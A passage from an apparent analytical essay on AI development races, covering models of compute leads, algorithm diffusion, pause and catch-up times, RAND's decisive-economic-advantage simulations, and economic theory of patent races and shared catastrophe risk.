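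Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and *GATE* also turn research inputs into software efficiency, which they multiply by training compute. Both are "semi-endogenous", meaning that research drives growth, but growth continues only while the research input keeps increasing.

A model with one frontier has no compute ratio between developers, so it cannot produce a lead. Someone who adds a follower has to decide where its algorithms come from. If it receives the frontier's algorithms, the lag in the running example is 11 months. If it has to develop its own under the research law, using its own compute, the lag is 20 months. The forecast for the frontier is the same in both cases. In comments accompanying the model, Kokotajlo says he does not expect any company to gain as large a lead as the fictional OpenBrain does in his group's *AI 2027* scenario, but this is his own judgment, not an output of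 the model.

Fitting the law to past growth does not settle the question either. Suppose every developer's research compute quadruples each year. The industry's total research compute then quadruples too, so efficiency grows at r × n whether developers pool their discoveries or keep them to themselves. Cunningham and colleagues estimate r by dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of research effort, so their estimate could describe a single company or the whole industry. Distinguishing the two cases requires comparing developers.

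### Researchers as the scarce input

The k^r result assumes that compute is the only research input. Some evidence suggests that labor matters more than compute. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) fits five decades of AI research output with a model in which a 1% increase in compute raises output by 0.2% and a 1% increase in labor raises it by 0.8%. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add labor to their law, with weights of about 0.67 for researchers at OpenAI and 0.33 for compute.

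Recent budgets suggest the opposite. Cunningham and colleagues show that if companies divide their money sensibly, each input's share of spending should approximate its weight in research. In Epoch AI's breakdown of company accounts, research and development compute cost about three times as much as staff at MiniMax and two and a half times as much at Z.ai. At Anthropic it cost $4.1 billion in 2025, compared with $2.9 billion for staff and everything else apart from inference compute. These figures suggest a weight for labor of about 0.3 at the two Chinese companies and no more than about 0.4 at Anthropic. These estimates are rough because staff costs include people who do no research and the compute includes final training runs.

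The value of a compute advantage depends heavily on the weight. In the next table, the leader has ten times the compute but the same number of equally good researchers, and r is 0.95.

| Weight of labor in research | Leader's efficiency advantage |
|---|---|
| 0 (compute only) | 8.9 |
| 0.3 | 4.6 |
| 0.67 | 2.1 |
| 0.8 | 1.5 |

With a weight of 0.67 and research staff growing 2.5-fold a year at both developers, the lag is 15 months instead of 20. (Cunningham and colleagues cite staff growth of two- to threefold a year at frontier companies.)

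But companies with more compute usually also have more researchers, since the same investment pays for both. If the leader in this example also had 4.6 times the research staff, the follower would be 20 months behind on both inputs and would again be an exact delayed copy. The labor objection therefore applies most strongly to a company with excellent researchers and few chips, which is how DeepSeek's supporters describe it. A large difference in pay makes it hard for such a company to keep its researchers.

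All of this assumes that researchers can partly make up for missing compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tested that assumption with two models and got opposite results. Compute and labor are strong substitutes in the baseline model, but they are strong complements in the alternative, which accounts for the need to scale up experiments along with frontier models, so extra researchers achieve little without extra chips. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive and suggest that companies ask their managers how much faster research would go with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

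Even if experiments have to grow with the models, a developer with little compute is at less of a disadvantage than it seems, because it mostly needs to test methods for its own next model, and a smaller model needs smaller tests. A developer with ten times the compute would then run experiments that are ten times larger, not ten times as many. For every dollar of final training, OpenAI spent about $9.40 on other research and development compute, compared with $3.40 at MiniMax and $7.10 at Z.ai. Measured this way, OpenAI's advantage in experiments is less than threefold over MiniMax and only about 1.3-fold over Z.ai, instead of 41-fold and 24-fold. However, a small developer might never notice a method that works only at large scale.

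At the other extreme, small experiments may be enough to test new ideas. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. If most ideas could be tested with so little compute, the number of good researchers would limit progress, not the supply of chips. A compute lead gives the full k^r advantage only between these extremes, where experiments need a lot of compute and every developer needs about the same amount for each one.

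## Models with partial spillovers

Real developers do their own research and also learn from one another. A model with partial spillovers therefore has to include both how fast the leader pulls ahead through its own research and how fast its methods reach the follower. In the simplest version, whether the lead levels off or keeps growing depends on the balance between these two rates.

### One equation for the efficiency gap

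Suppose the efficiency gap x (the logarithm of the efficiency ratio) changes over time according to

dx/dt = d + (ψ − δ) × x.

The constant d is the leader's research advantage, the extra efficiency growth it gets each year, regardless of the size of the gap, from having more compute or better researchers. The feedback ψ is the extra growth the leader gets from each unit of gap, for example because better algorithms let it run more experiments on the same chips. Automated research could raise ψ greatly. The diffusion rate δ is the same as before, but measured per year instead of per month.

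If δ is larger than ψ, a wider gap slows its own growth. The gap stops changing when it reaches

x = d ÷ (δ − ψ).

If ψ is smaller than δ, the follower never quite catches up, but the lead stays bounded. If they are equal, the gap grows by d every year. If ψ is larger, the gap grows faster as it widens, without limit, and any head start will grow even if the leader has no research advantage.

Suppose two developers start with equal efficiency, d is 0.4 a year and δ is 0.7. If ψ is 0.2, the gap settles at 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8, so the leader's algorithms end up 2.2 times as efficient as the follower's. If ψ is 0.9 instead, the gap never settles.

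| Year | Efficiency ratio, ψ = 0.2 | Efficiency ratio, ψ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 31 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 350,000 |

After one year the two cases look almost the same, so an observer who saw only the size of the lead could not tell them apart.

The lead in time behaves differently even in the second case. Diffusion passes on part of the leader's acceleration, so the follower's growth speeds up too, and the lag approaches a constant:

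lag = ln(ψ ÷ δ) ÷ (ψ − δ).

With a ψ of 0.9 and a δ of 0.7, the follower ends up hundreds of thousands of times less efficient but only about 15 months behind, much like the second of Kokotajlo's two cars. A lag can therefore stay the same for years even with a runaway lead in efficiency.

### Adding diffusion to the research law

The feedback from being ahead can also be negative, because under the research law the leader has already used up the easier ideas. In the running example, where the leader has ten times the compute and every year compute quadruples and efficiency triples, this feedback, ψ, is about −1.4 a year near the point where a private lead levels off.

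Diffusion can be added to the same law. In the long run, the leader's efficiency still grows at g, and the follower's grows at the same rate from its own research and diffusion combined. The gap settles where

g × [1 − k^(−p) × e^(bx)] = δ × x.

The left side is the amount by which the leader's own research outpaces the follower's, and the right side is what diffusion gives back. With p equal to 1, the running example gives these results:

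| Share of the gap that diffusion closes each month | Efficiency ratio | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 20 months |
| 2.5% | 4.2 | 18 months |
| 5% | 3.0 | 16 months |
| 10.6% | 1.9 | 14 months |
| 25% | 1.4 | 13 months |
| All, immediately | 1 | 11 months |

Even slow diffusion has a large effect on the efficiency ratio. If the follower learns 5% of the gap each month, the leader's advantage in algorithms falls by half. The lag shrinks less, because most of it comes from the compute ratio.

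Because ψ can be negative, a follower may catch up without copying anyone if it has easier improvements left to make. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) tried to separate these two explanations by predicting the capability of each developer's new model from that of its previous model and that of the best rival. Developers improved more in the areas where they lagged, but a stronger rival did not predict a stronger new model (estimated effect −0.08, standard error 0.12). The study suggests diminishing returns as one possible explanation for this pattern.

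That is only weak evidence against diffusion. The margin of error includes a modest positive effect, and the statistical model removes any improvement that all developers share in a given quarter. If a new method spread to the whole industry within three months, the study would not count that spread as learning from a rival.

### How long a leader can afford to stop

Gan's model of an international pause shows what partial diffusion means for a leader that slows down or stops. If the follower's own research adds a constant amount a to its capability each month and the leader moves at a constant speed v, the capability gap G changes by

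dG/dt = v − a − δ × G.

This has the same form as the equation for x, with v − a as the leader's advantage and no feedback. When the leader halts, v is zero, and the gap shrinks at the rate a + δ × G. Own research removes a fixed amount every month, while diffusion removes a fixed share of whatever is left. Solving for the moment when the gap reaches zero gives the catch-up time,

T = (1 ÷ δ) × ln(1 + δG ÷ a),

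where G is the gap at the moment of the halt.

Suppose the follower is 29.5 points behind, its own research adds one point a month, and diffusion closes 13.3% of the gap each month. When the leader halts, the follower is gaining 4.9 points a month, of which 3.9 come from diffusion. At that speed it would close the gap in six months, so its lag is six months. But diffusion adds less as the gap closes, so after six months the follower is still 9.2 points behind and needs another six months to catch up.

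Diffusion narrows the gap but cannot by itself put the follower ahead, so a leader that slows down without stopping loses its lead only if its speed, v, falls below the speed of the follower's own research, a. If v is at least a, the gap approaches (v − a) ÷ δ but never closes. If v is less than a, the follower eventually overtakes the leader, unless the leader reaches its final goal first.

In Gan's main version, the follower's own research also speeds up as its compute and models improve. Gan set diffusion's contribution (10.6% of the gap each month, and 81% of the follower's initial progress) so that a six-month lag would lead to a 12-month catch-up time.

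Those two time targets come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of proposals for regulating American developers. It puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, since much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms discovered in America. The implied share of the follower's progress that comes from diffusion is sensitive to these estimates. In the constant-speed model with a 12-month catch-up time, it is 94% if the lag is four months and 58% if the lag is eight.

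The targets also imply that the follower is very weak at research. At the same capability and date, its own research runs at 13% of the leader's full speed. Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace, so this is what a developer would achieve with 1.7% of the leader's compute, a ratio of nearly 60 to 1. That is wider than the gap in spending on research compute between OpenAI and MiniMax, although Gan's follower represents a whole country. A follower with more compute would catch up sooner:

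| Leader's compute relative to the follower's | Share of the follower's initial progress from diffusion | Catch-up time after a halt |
|---|---|---|
| 58 | 81% | 12 months |
| 14 | 61% | 9.1 months |
| 6 | 41% | 7.6 months |
| 2 | None | 6 months |

(The follower is six months behind and initially keeps pace with the leader in every row. The compute ratios convert Gan's figures for research speed.)

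All four followers have the same lag, but the leader can stop for twice as long in the first row as in the last. The lag alone does not show how secure a lead is, because it leaves out how much of the follower's progress depends on the leader.

A lead can also become less secure while the gap stays the same. During a pause that both sides observe, their compute keeps growing. If the follower secretly resumed research, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level if it started at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it started after one year, and 5.7 months if it started after two.

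Even under the overtaking rule, the leader in this calibration can keep its lead indefinitely by spending only 0.86% of its compute on capability research, compared with 50% at full speed. If it spends 0.5%, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. The follower then has trouble staying ahead because it no longer has anyone to learn from. In one scenario, the leader pauses for 36 months and the follower secretly passes it, but the leader restarts and still reaches the final milestone first.

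The formula for catch-up time also implies that a government could lengthen it by reducing either the follower's own research or diffusion. With a 12-month catch-up time and a six-month lag, a 10% cut in either adds about 0.6 months. In the full model, halving the diffusion rate raises the catch-up time to 14.9 months, while cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter raises it to 13.5 months.

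### Leads that reinforce one another

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organization RAND, studies a leader that gains from being ahead in several ways at once, whereas a constant-speed leader in Gan's model gains nothing. The model follows two blocs of countries after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that can replace human labor in any job. The leader has a decisive economic advantage when economic feedback keeps widening its lead, so that the follower cannot restore the balance in any useful amount of time.

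Sytsma follows three logarithmic gaps between the blocs. The technology gap, x, covers the quality of technology in general, not just the efficiency of algorithms. The deployment gap, z, measures how widely each bloc uses AI in its economy, and the hardware gap, h, measures the chips, data centers and energy available to run it. Once the leader's temporary head start has faded, the gaps change as follows when hardware is plentiful:

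dx/dt = λx × x + β × z

dz/dt = ρ × x + λz × z

dh/dt = λh × h + μ × y.

Each λ describes how a gap's size affects its own growth. If λ is negative, the gap shrinks as the follower catches up, and if it is positive, the gap grows faster the larger it gets. λx corresponds to ψ − δ in the equation for the efficiency gap, so it combines feedback and diffusion. The other parameters describe how the gaps affect each other. Wider use of AI generates experience that improves the technology (β), better technology encourages wider use (ρ), and the leader invests part of its higher income, y, in hardware (μ).

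With plentiful hardware, the technology and deployment gaps close only if two conditions hold:

- λx + λz < 0. (This sum is the trace of the matrix of coefficients. The two gaps must shrink by themselves on balance.)
- λx × λz > β × ρ. (This makes the determinant of the matrix positive. The tendency of the gaps to shrink must outweigh their effect on each other.)

Under the second condition, a lead can compound even though technology diffuses. Suppose λx and λz are both −0.15, so either gap would halve in under five years on its own. If β is 0.2 and ρ is 0.4, their product is 0.08, which exceeds the 0.0225 product of λx and λz. Deployment then rebuilds the technology lead faster than diffusion reduces it, and the technology lead does the same for deployment. Both gaps eventually grow by about 13% a year. A model with only one gap and the same λx would predict convergence.

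If hardware is scarce, the leader cannot use AI as widely as it would like, and its technology improves only through the deployment that its hardware allows. An extra term in the deployment equation holds deployment back when it outruns hardware. The relevant loop now runs from income to hardware to deployment to technology and back to income. If investment responds quickly to productivity, the gaps close only if λx + λh + μ is negative and λx × (λh + μ) is greater than β × μ. (A further condition, that the hardware limit on deployment be strong enough, always holds when λz is negative.)

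Scarce hardware usually slows divergence, but it can also protect the leader's advantage. A follower with a lower income cannot build data centers as fast, so it also falls further behind in experience.

### Testing the four scenarios

Sytsma illustrates the model with four sets of values. "Scaling wall" has gaps that close quickly and weak connections between them. "Stable gap" has moderate values throughout. "Development flywheel" combines fast diffusion with very strong connections between technology and deployment. "Intelligence explosion" has a λx of 0.1, so the technology gap feeds on itself. Applying the conditions to these values gives the rate at which the gaps eventually grow or shrink:

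| Scenario | Yearly change, plentiful hardware | Yearly change, scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | −18% | −22% |
| Stable gap | +13% | −2% |
| Development flywheel | +70% | +15% |
| Intelligence explosion | +14% | +20% |

(Investment responds quickly to productivity. The rates are continuous and apply to the logarithmic gaps.)

Three of the scenarios behave as their names suggest whether or not hardware is scarce, but "Stable gap" does so only when hardware is scarce. It uses the values from the example above, so it diverges when hardware is plentiful. It is stable only because the deployment gap outgrows the hardware gap and reaches the hardware limit.

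Even then it is only just stable, since λx × (λh + μ) is 0.015 and β × μ is 0.010. The gaps shrink by about 2% a year and take more than 30 years to halve, so the lead looks persistent over Sytsma's 20-year horizon. If the leader reinvested slightly more of its income (a μ of 0.065 instead of 0.05), the gap would grow without limit. Sytsma reports that varying the main parameters by 20% almost never changed a scenario's outcome, but over 20 years, very slow growth is hard to distinguish from very slow decline.

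The flywheel also reaches the hardware limit, which cuts its growth from 70% a year to 15%. From then on, the leader's advantage depends on investing its income in hardware. The same change occurs in Sytsma's larger set of simulations, where a pure flywheel almost never lasts long enough to produce an extreme lead.

### How the upper limit on feedback shapes the results

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with parameters drawn at random from wide ranges. The most important range is that of λx, from −0.30 to 0.50. The lower end comes from research on how quickly knowledge spreads and becomes obsolete. The upper end has no historical precedent, and Sytsma builds it from estimates by Eth and Davidson in four steps:

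1. Software progress doubles effective compute about every six months, which is a logarithmic growth rate of about 1.4 a year.
2. Automating research makes this progress four times as fast, which adds three times 1.4.
3. Only half of software progress matters for the general quality of technology.
4. Only a quarter of the speed-up remains as a lasting gap between the blocs after diffusion and imitation.

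Multiplying 0.25 × 0.5 × 3 × 1.4 gives about 0.53, which Sytsma rounds down to 0.5. The factor of 0.5 has some support from studies of how much algorithms contribute to AI progress, but the factor of 0.25 is an assumption.

A bigger problem than these guesses is that Sytsma uses the result of the calculation for λx, which multiplies the existing gap. The calculation gives how much faster the leader's technology grows than the follower's, which is a constant amount per year, like d in the equation for the efficiency gap. A λx of 0.5 adds the estimated speed-up only when x is 1, meaning that the leader's technology is 2.7 times as good as the follower's. It adds less when the gap is smaller and more when the gap is larger. A λx of 0.5 also always produces an unbounded lead, whereas a constant advantage of 0.5 would produce a bounded one if diffusion were stronger than feedback.

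This choice largely determines the results. With the ranges Sytsma uses for the other parameters, every run with a positive λx diverges, whether or not hardware is scarce. Since the draws are uniform, about 62% of runs have a positive λx, regardless of the rest of the model.

Between 20% and 24% of the simulations converge, depending on how long the leader's initial head start lasts and how quickly investment responds. The rest diverge, but some so slowly that the gap hardly matters. Sytsma therefore also counts the runs in which the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's within 20 years, which requires the leader's income to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's. In the diverging runs that don't reach that ratio, the leader ends with an average of only 1.3 times the follower's income.

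| Initial head start | Runs reaching a 100-fold gap, fast investment | Runs reaching a 100-fold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

A longer head start makes extreme leads more common but barely changes how many runs diverge, because whether a lead grows depends on the parameters. The head start affects how far the lead has grown after 20 years.

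Of the 2,024 runs that reach a 100-fold gap, 1,942 (96%) have a positive λx. In another 80, the main driver is reinvestment of income in hardware, and in the remaining two it is the flywheel. In Sytsma's summary of the work, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the median time to a 100-fold gap is about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and 14.5 years without it.

The paper also stresses that 82 runs reached the threshold of a 100-fold gap through accumulation alone, which shows that this path exists in the model. But about 1,500 of the 4,000 runs must have had a negative λx. Of those, only about one in twenty reached the threshold, and more than half converged. Extreme dominance is therefore rare in this model when diffusion outweighs feedback in technology, and assuming that feedback outweighs diffusion amounts to assuming divergence.

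Sytsma also tests whether the follower can prevent a 100-fold gap by acting once the leader's income is five times its own. A strong version of the most aggressive policy, which slows the leader's research and limits its hardware, succeeds in 93% of the runs without self-reinforcing technology but only 12% of those with it. The policy works when it can push the system back below the threshold. The 12% success rate is partly due to the policy's size, since it lowers λx by only 0.06, which is too little when λx is large, and λx may be as high as 0.5.

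### Whether diffusion grows with the gap

All of these thresholds come from linear equations, in which diffusion closes the same share of a small gap as of a large one, so a gap that starts to diverge never stops growing. But a follower that is far behind may have much more to copy and a stronger reason to do so. Sytsma acknowledges this and notes that if catch-up intensified as the gap widened, fewer cases would diverge, and those that did would approach a very large but finite gap.

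The size of the gap depends on how strongly diffusion responds to it, and a fairly modest response is enough to keep the gap moderate. In the earlier example with a ψ of 0.9, the efficiency gap grew without limit because δ stayed at 0.7. If δ instead rises by 0.05 for each unit of x, the gap settles at 5.5, making the leader about 240 times as efficient. If δ rises by 0.2 for each unit, the gap settles at 2, and the leader is only 7.4 times as efficient.

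Diffusion could also weaken as the gap widens. Benhabib and Spiegel (2005), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, compare two ways technology might spread between countries. In the exponential form, a country that is behind always gets a boost that helps it catch up. In the logistic form, the boost levels off, and a country with too little human capital may grow more slowly than the leader. Their 2003 working paper found support for the logistic form in country data from 1960 to 1995.

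If AI methods spread in the same way, a leader could keep pulling further ahead even without feedback. Suppose ψ is zero and diffusion adds at most 0.7 a year to the follower's growth, however far behind it is. With a research advantage of 0.4 a year, the gap stops growing once the leader is about 2.3 times as efficient as the follower. An advantage of 0.8 a year is more than diffusion can offset, so the gap grows forever. If diffusion's contribution instead kept rising in proportion to the gap, the same advantage would leave the leader only about three times as efficient.

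A follower with too little compute to test or use the leader's methods would be in a similar position to a country with too little capital. For such a follower, a higher δ at larger gaps would be the wrong correction to the linear model. The comparison is imperfect, partly because a leading laboratory's rivals already employ skilled researchers.

### Learning in both directions

The models described so far let the follower learn from the leader but not the reverse. Leaders also adopt their rivals' ideas, as they could with the methods DeepSeek published. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models a network of developers that all learn from one another. Each developer has a reproduction number, which weighs how much an improvement in its AI helps its later research against how much harder further progress has become. Small improvements grow over successive rounds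 of development if this number is above one and fade if it is below one.

Spillovers between developers can raise the industry's reproduction number above one even when each developer's own number is below one. Suppose two identical developers each have a reproduction number of 0.6, and each also gains 0.5 units of improvement from every unit the other makes. If both make one unit of improvement, each gains 1.1 units in the next round, so the industry as a whole accelerates. If only one does, it gains 0.6 units in the next round and its rival gains 0.5, so the same spillovers also narrow the gap between their improvements from 1 unit to 0.1.

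Faster progress across the industry is therefore not evidence that the leader is pulling away. In Burtsev's simulation of closed laboratories, the leader has a reproduction number of exactly one, little knowledge passes between laboratories, and their capabilities gradually diverge. In the simulation of an open industry, three developers with reproduction numbers below one share their improvements widely. Although they put in 20% less research effort, the time from human-level to superhuman AI falls from 6.1 years to 2.8. Burtsev chose the values to illustrate the mechanism, and estimating them would require measuring how much each developer's improvements help the others.

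## Whether leaders or followers have more reason to invest

The models in the previous sections take research effort as given. Real companies choose how much to spend, and the choice depends partly on their position. A leader may spend less because it is already ahead, or spend heavily to protect its lead. A follower may spend more to catch up, or give up because it expects to lose. These choices widen any gap that compute and secrecy have opened if leaders invest more than followers, and narrow it if followers invest more.

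Economists first studied the question in models of races for a single patent, and later in models of industries where firms keep innovating. Several 2026 models of AI companies use the same methods and add a danger that all the companies share.

### When a small lead ends the race

In a patent race, the first firm to make a discovery takes the whole prize. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983) asked how far ahead a firm has to be before its rival gives up. In their first model, two firms pay the same yearly cost for research, and a firm's chance of success rises with the total time it has spent on the problem. One firm starts slightly earlier. A firm researching alone would expect to make money, but if both firms continued until the discovery, both would expect to lose money.

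The later firm drops out at once, however small the head start, because it has no way of becoming the more likely winner. If both firms kept going, the one that started first would also be the first to gain enough experience to make staying in worthwhile against an active rival. It would never quit after that, and the later firm would have to quit because it would still expect a loss. The later firm can foresee this, so it has no reason to begin, even though its chance of making the discovery may be almost as good as the leader's.

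A follower may still have reason to compete if it can leapfrog the leader, for example through luck. If the research requires a preliminary invention and then a development stage, and the timing of the invention is random, a less experienced firm may make the invention first and become the favorite. That chance can make it worth competing from behind.

Secrecy also allows leapfrogging. In another version of the model, each firm learns of its rival's actions one period late. In each period a firm can take one step toward the discovery, or two steps at more than double the cost. A follower that is two or more steps behind drops out, and the leader then takes one step per period. If the firms are level near the finish, both take two steps per period. If the follower is only one step behind, both firms must be unpredictable in their choice of pace.

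For example, suppose the prize is worth 20, one step costs 1.5 and two steps at once cost 4. The leader needs one more step and the follower needs two. If the leader always took one step, the follower would take two and win half the time. If the leader always took two, the follower would quit, and the leader would be wasting money on the second step. In equilibrium, the leader takes one step 40% of the time and the follower quits 75% of the time, so the leader wins 95% of the time. As the delay in observing the rival shrinks toward zero, even a follower one step behind drops out.

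AI companies also learn about one another's progress late, as they did when OpenAI kept quiet about o1 for months. But the drop-out result holds only if two firms cannot both afford to finish the race. An AI developer that is behind but can still sell the second-best model has a reason to continue that a firm losing a patent race does not have.

### Effort at each position

In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, Harris and Vickers (1985) found that the winner of a race for an indivisible prize often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. Competition affects the winner only in the first stage, if at all.

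That changes when progress is uncertain. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, combined chance with strategic behavior and found that the leader works harder than the follower, and that efforts rise as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found the same pattern in a two-stage race, where the leader does more research and both firms speed up if the follower catches up.

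*Understanding Perpetual R and D Races* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2008) found that in most versions of its laboratory experiment one player ended up with an entrenched lead, and that players invested most when they were close together in the race.

However, the theory does not guarantee that pattern. *A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead* (Hörner, 2004) studies two firms that innovate repeatedly and finds that competition is generally not fiercest when they are closest. A firm that is sufficiently ahead invests to put its lead out of reach, while a firm that is behind invests to regain the lead and to stop its rival from getting further ahead.

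In practice, followers do not always give way either. Doraszelski (2003) cites Celera Genomics, which started behind in the race to sequence the human genome but completed a draft in 2000 and, by his account, beat the public Human Genome Project. Models at the time could not explain this, because in some of them accumulated knowledge had no effect on strategy, and in the others the follower gave way to the leader.

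### What a tie would cost the leader

Leaders often try harder partly because they have more profit to lose than followers have to gain by catching up. Suppose a leader earns 10 a year and its rival earns nothing, while level firms compete on price and earn 3 each. If the follower catches up, the leader loses 7 a year and the follower gains 3. The leader would pay up to 7 a year to prevent a tie, and the follower would pay up to 3 to bring one about.

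In general, let the leader earn L, the follower F and each level firm T. The leader has more at stake if L − T is greater than T − F, which is the same as

L + F > 2T.

So the leader has more reason to invest whenever the two firms earn more in total with a clear leader than when level. In the example, they earn 10 with a clear leader and 6 when level. If level firms earned 6 each, for a total of 12, the follower would have more reason to invest, because it would gain 6 from a tie while the leader would lose only 4.

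Budd, Harris and Vickers (1993), in *A Model of the Evolution of Duopoly*, studied this effect in a model of two firms whose efforts, along with chance, determine how the gap between them changes. The gap tends to move toward states in which the firms' joint payoff is higher. That payoff is profit minus the cost of effort, and effort costs can favor a different state than profits do. For example, a firm may push toward a position where it can work less hard.

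Expectations can also sustain themselves, because the pattern of effort costs affects how the gap evolves, which in turn affects effort. In some of the simulations by Budd and colleagues, the follower worked harder than the leader even though every other effect favored the leader, so the joint-profit effect is only a tendency.

The replacement effect, which Kenneth Arrow described in 1962, gives leaders less reason to invest than followers. Suppose a breakthrough would raise a sole leader's profit from 10 to 12. The leader would gain only 2, because most of the new profit replaces profit it already earns. A follower that made the same breakthrough and took over the market would gain 12. Aghion, Harris and colleagues explain in *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (2000) that in some growth models, this effect leads the incumbent to do no research and leave innovation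 to outsiders.

The two effects rest on different assumptions about what will happen if the leader does nothing. With the breakthrough, the leader earns 12. If it would otherwise keep earning 10, it gains 2. If it would otherwise fall into a tie and earn 3, it gains 9. If a rival would otherwise take the whole market, the leader gains 12, as much as the rival would. The replacement effect is therefore strongest for a leader that feels safe, and the joint-profit effect for one with a rival close behind.

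### Drawing level before taking the lead

The step-by-step model of Aghion and colleagues includes both effects. Each industry has two firms, and each innovation lowers a firm's costs by a fixed proportion. A follower has to catch up before it can take the lead. It can catch up through its own research or by imitation, which costs nothing and succeeds at a rate that depends on how easy copying is. A single success closes the gap, whatever its size.

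In the simplest version, the lead can never exceed one step, so the leader does no research. This approximates an industry with innovations so large that one step gives the leader nearly all the available profit. The example above fits this case. With total sales of 10 and moderately close substitutes, the model's profit formula gives an overwhelming leader a profit of 10, its rival nothing, and level firms 3 each.

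Let u be the number of innovations per year that a level firm can expect from its research, and w the same rate for a follower. Research at rate u costs c × u²/2 a year, the interest rate is i, and imitation closes a gap at rate m. The efforts then satisfy

u²/2 + (i + m) × u = 7 ÷ c

w²/2 + (i + m + u) × w = 3 ÷ c + u²/2.

The 7 is what a level firm gains by taking the lead, and the 3 is what a follower gains by drawing level. The follower also gets a chance to compete for the lead, which accounts for the last term. With c at 20 and an interest rate of 5%, the equations give these results:

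| Imitation rate (m) | Level firm's innovation rate (u) | Follower's innovation rate (w) | Share of time level | New frontier innovations per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.44 | 22% | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.23 | 45% | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 66% | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 86% | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 97% | 0.13 |

Easier imitation reduces every firm's research. A lead is worth less if it will not last, and a follower has less reason to fund research when it can soon copy the results. But imitation also keeps firms level more often, and that is when they invest most. A little imitation therefore speeds up progress at the frontier, while a lot slows it down. Aghion and colleagues found the same pattern in most of the cases they examined, but when price competition was close to its maximum, even a little imitation could slow growth.

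This changes how to read the equation for the efficiency gap, which assumed that the leader's research advantage doesn't depend on the diffusion rate. If companies choose how much effort to put into research, faster diffusion also reduces their reward for it.

Whether the follower or the leader does more research depends partly on how strongly firms compete on price. If innovations are very small and price competition is less than perfect, a leader does about as much research as a firm level with its rival, while a follower five steps behind does about five times as much, because one success would close the whole gap. With perfect price competition, the same follower does almost no research, because drawing level would earn it no immediate profit.

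One success is unlikely to erase a long lead in AI, so the basic model fits less well than an extension by Aghion and colleagues in which catching up becomes harder as the gap grows. In the extension, leaders and firms level with their rivals do more research than in the basic model, because getting further ahead protects the lead. Followers do less, and industries spend less time with firms level.

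### Evidence from British industry

The model also predicts that price competition has mixed effects on innovation. If tougher competition cuts the profit of each level firm from 3 to 1 in the example without imitation, level firms gain more by pulling ahead, and their innovation rate rises from 0.79 to 0.90 a year. But a follower gains less by drawing level, so its rate falls from 0.44 to 0.40. The firms spend less time level, and frontier innovations fall from 0.34 to 0.32 a year.

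In *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005) looked for this mixture in data on 311 firms listed in London, covering 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by patents, giving more weight to those that other patents cited often, and competition by profit margins, with thinner margins indicating more competition.

Innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell. The estimated peak is at a profit margin of about 5% of sales, close to that of the median industry. According to the fitted curve, an otherwise similar industry with a 10% margin would produce about 36% fewer weighted patents than one at the peak, and an industry with no margin would produce 44% fewer.

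Innovation can itself affect competition, so the study also estimated the curve using changes in competition caused by privatizations, antitrust decisions and the European single market. This barely changed the curve. The shape was also the same when the study measured innovation by research spending, but that sample was much smaller and the result was not statistically significant.

The data also show, as predicted, that the technological gap between leaders and followers was wider in more competitive industries, and that the curve was steeper in industries where the gap was small. This supports the idea that firms with similar technology innovate to escape competition. The evidence is less informative about AI, because its measure of competition is the profit margin and none of the industries depended on buying ever larger amounts of computing power.

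### AI companies that share a danger

In the models so far, a firm that innovates harms only its rivals. The 2026 models of AI companies assume that advanced AI could cause a disaster that ends every company's profits, so even a selfish company has some reason to slow down.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can each choose any speed from a complete pause to a maximum. A safety threshold, representing what society can handle, rises at a fixed rate. The risk of disaster depends on how far the more advanced firm is above that threshold. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

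Only the frontier affects the risk, so the follower's research adds no danger until it catches up. In the equilibrium with restraint, the follower therefore always races. The leader races to a chosen distance above the threshold, then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. The leader has more reason to stop than the follower, which is the reverse of the usual result for patent races.

Restraint benefits both firms only if the danger is large enough. For example, suppose racing together would raise both firms' profits by 20% a year, and safety advances half as fast as the firms can. Both firms then do better by keeping pace with safety if the effective hazard is above 10% a year. Even so, each firm may race because it expects the other to. Fudenberg and Koh found that, of the two outcomes, only racing is an equilibrium at low hazards, both are at intermediate hazards, and only restraint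 is at high hazards.

Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their newest systems, because a firm that abandons it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This delay in observing rivals makes racing more attractive to both firms, whereas in the patent race it kept followers competing.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a related model in which two firms advance at the same speed and choose only when to stop for good. The outcome depends on how quickly each firm learns that the other has stopped. If they learn immediately, the race ends no later than when the yearly risk of disaster equals the percentage by which another year of progress would raise a firm's profit if its rival stood still. If the news reaches them slowly enough, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, in which disaster is certain.

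### Why publishing everything slows the race

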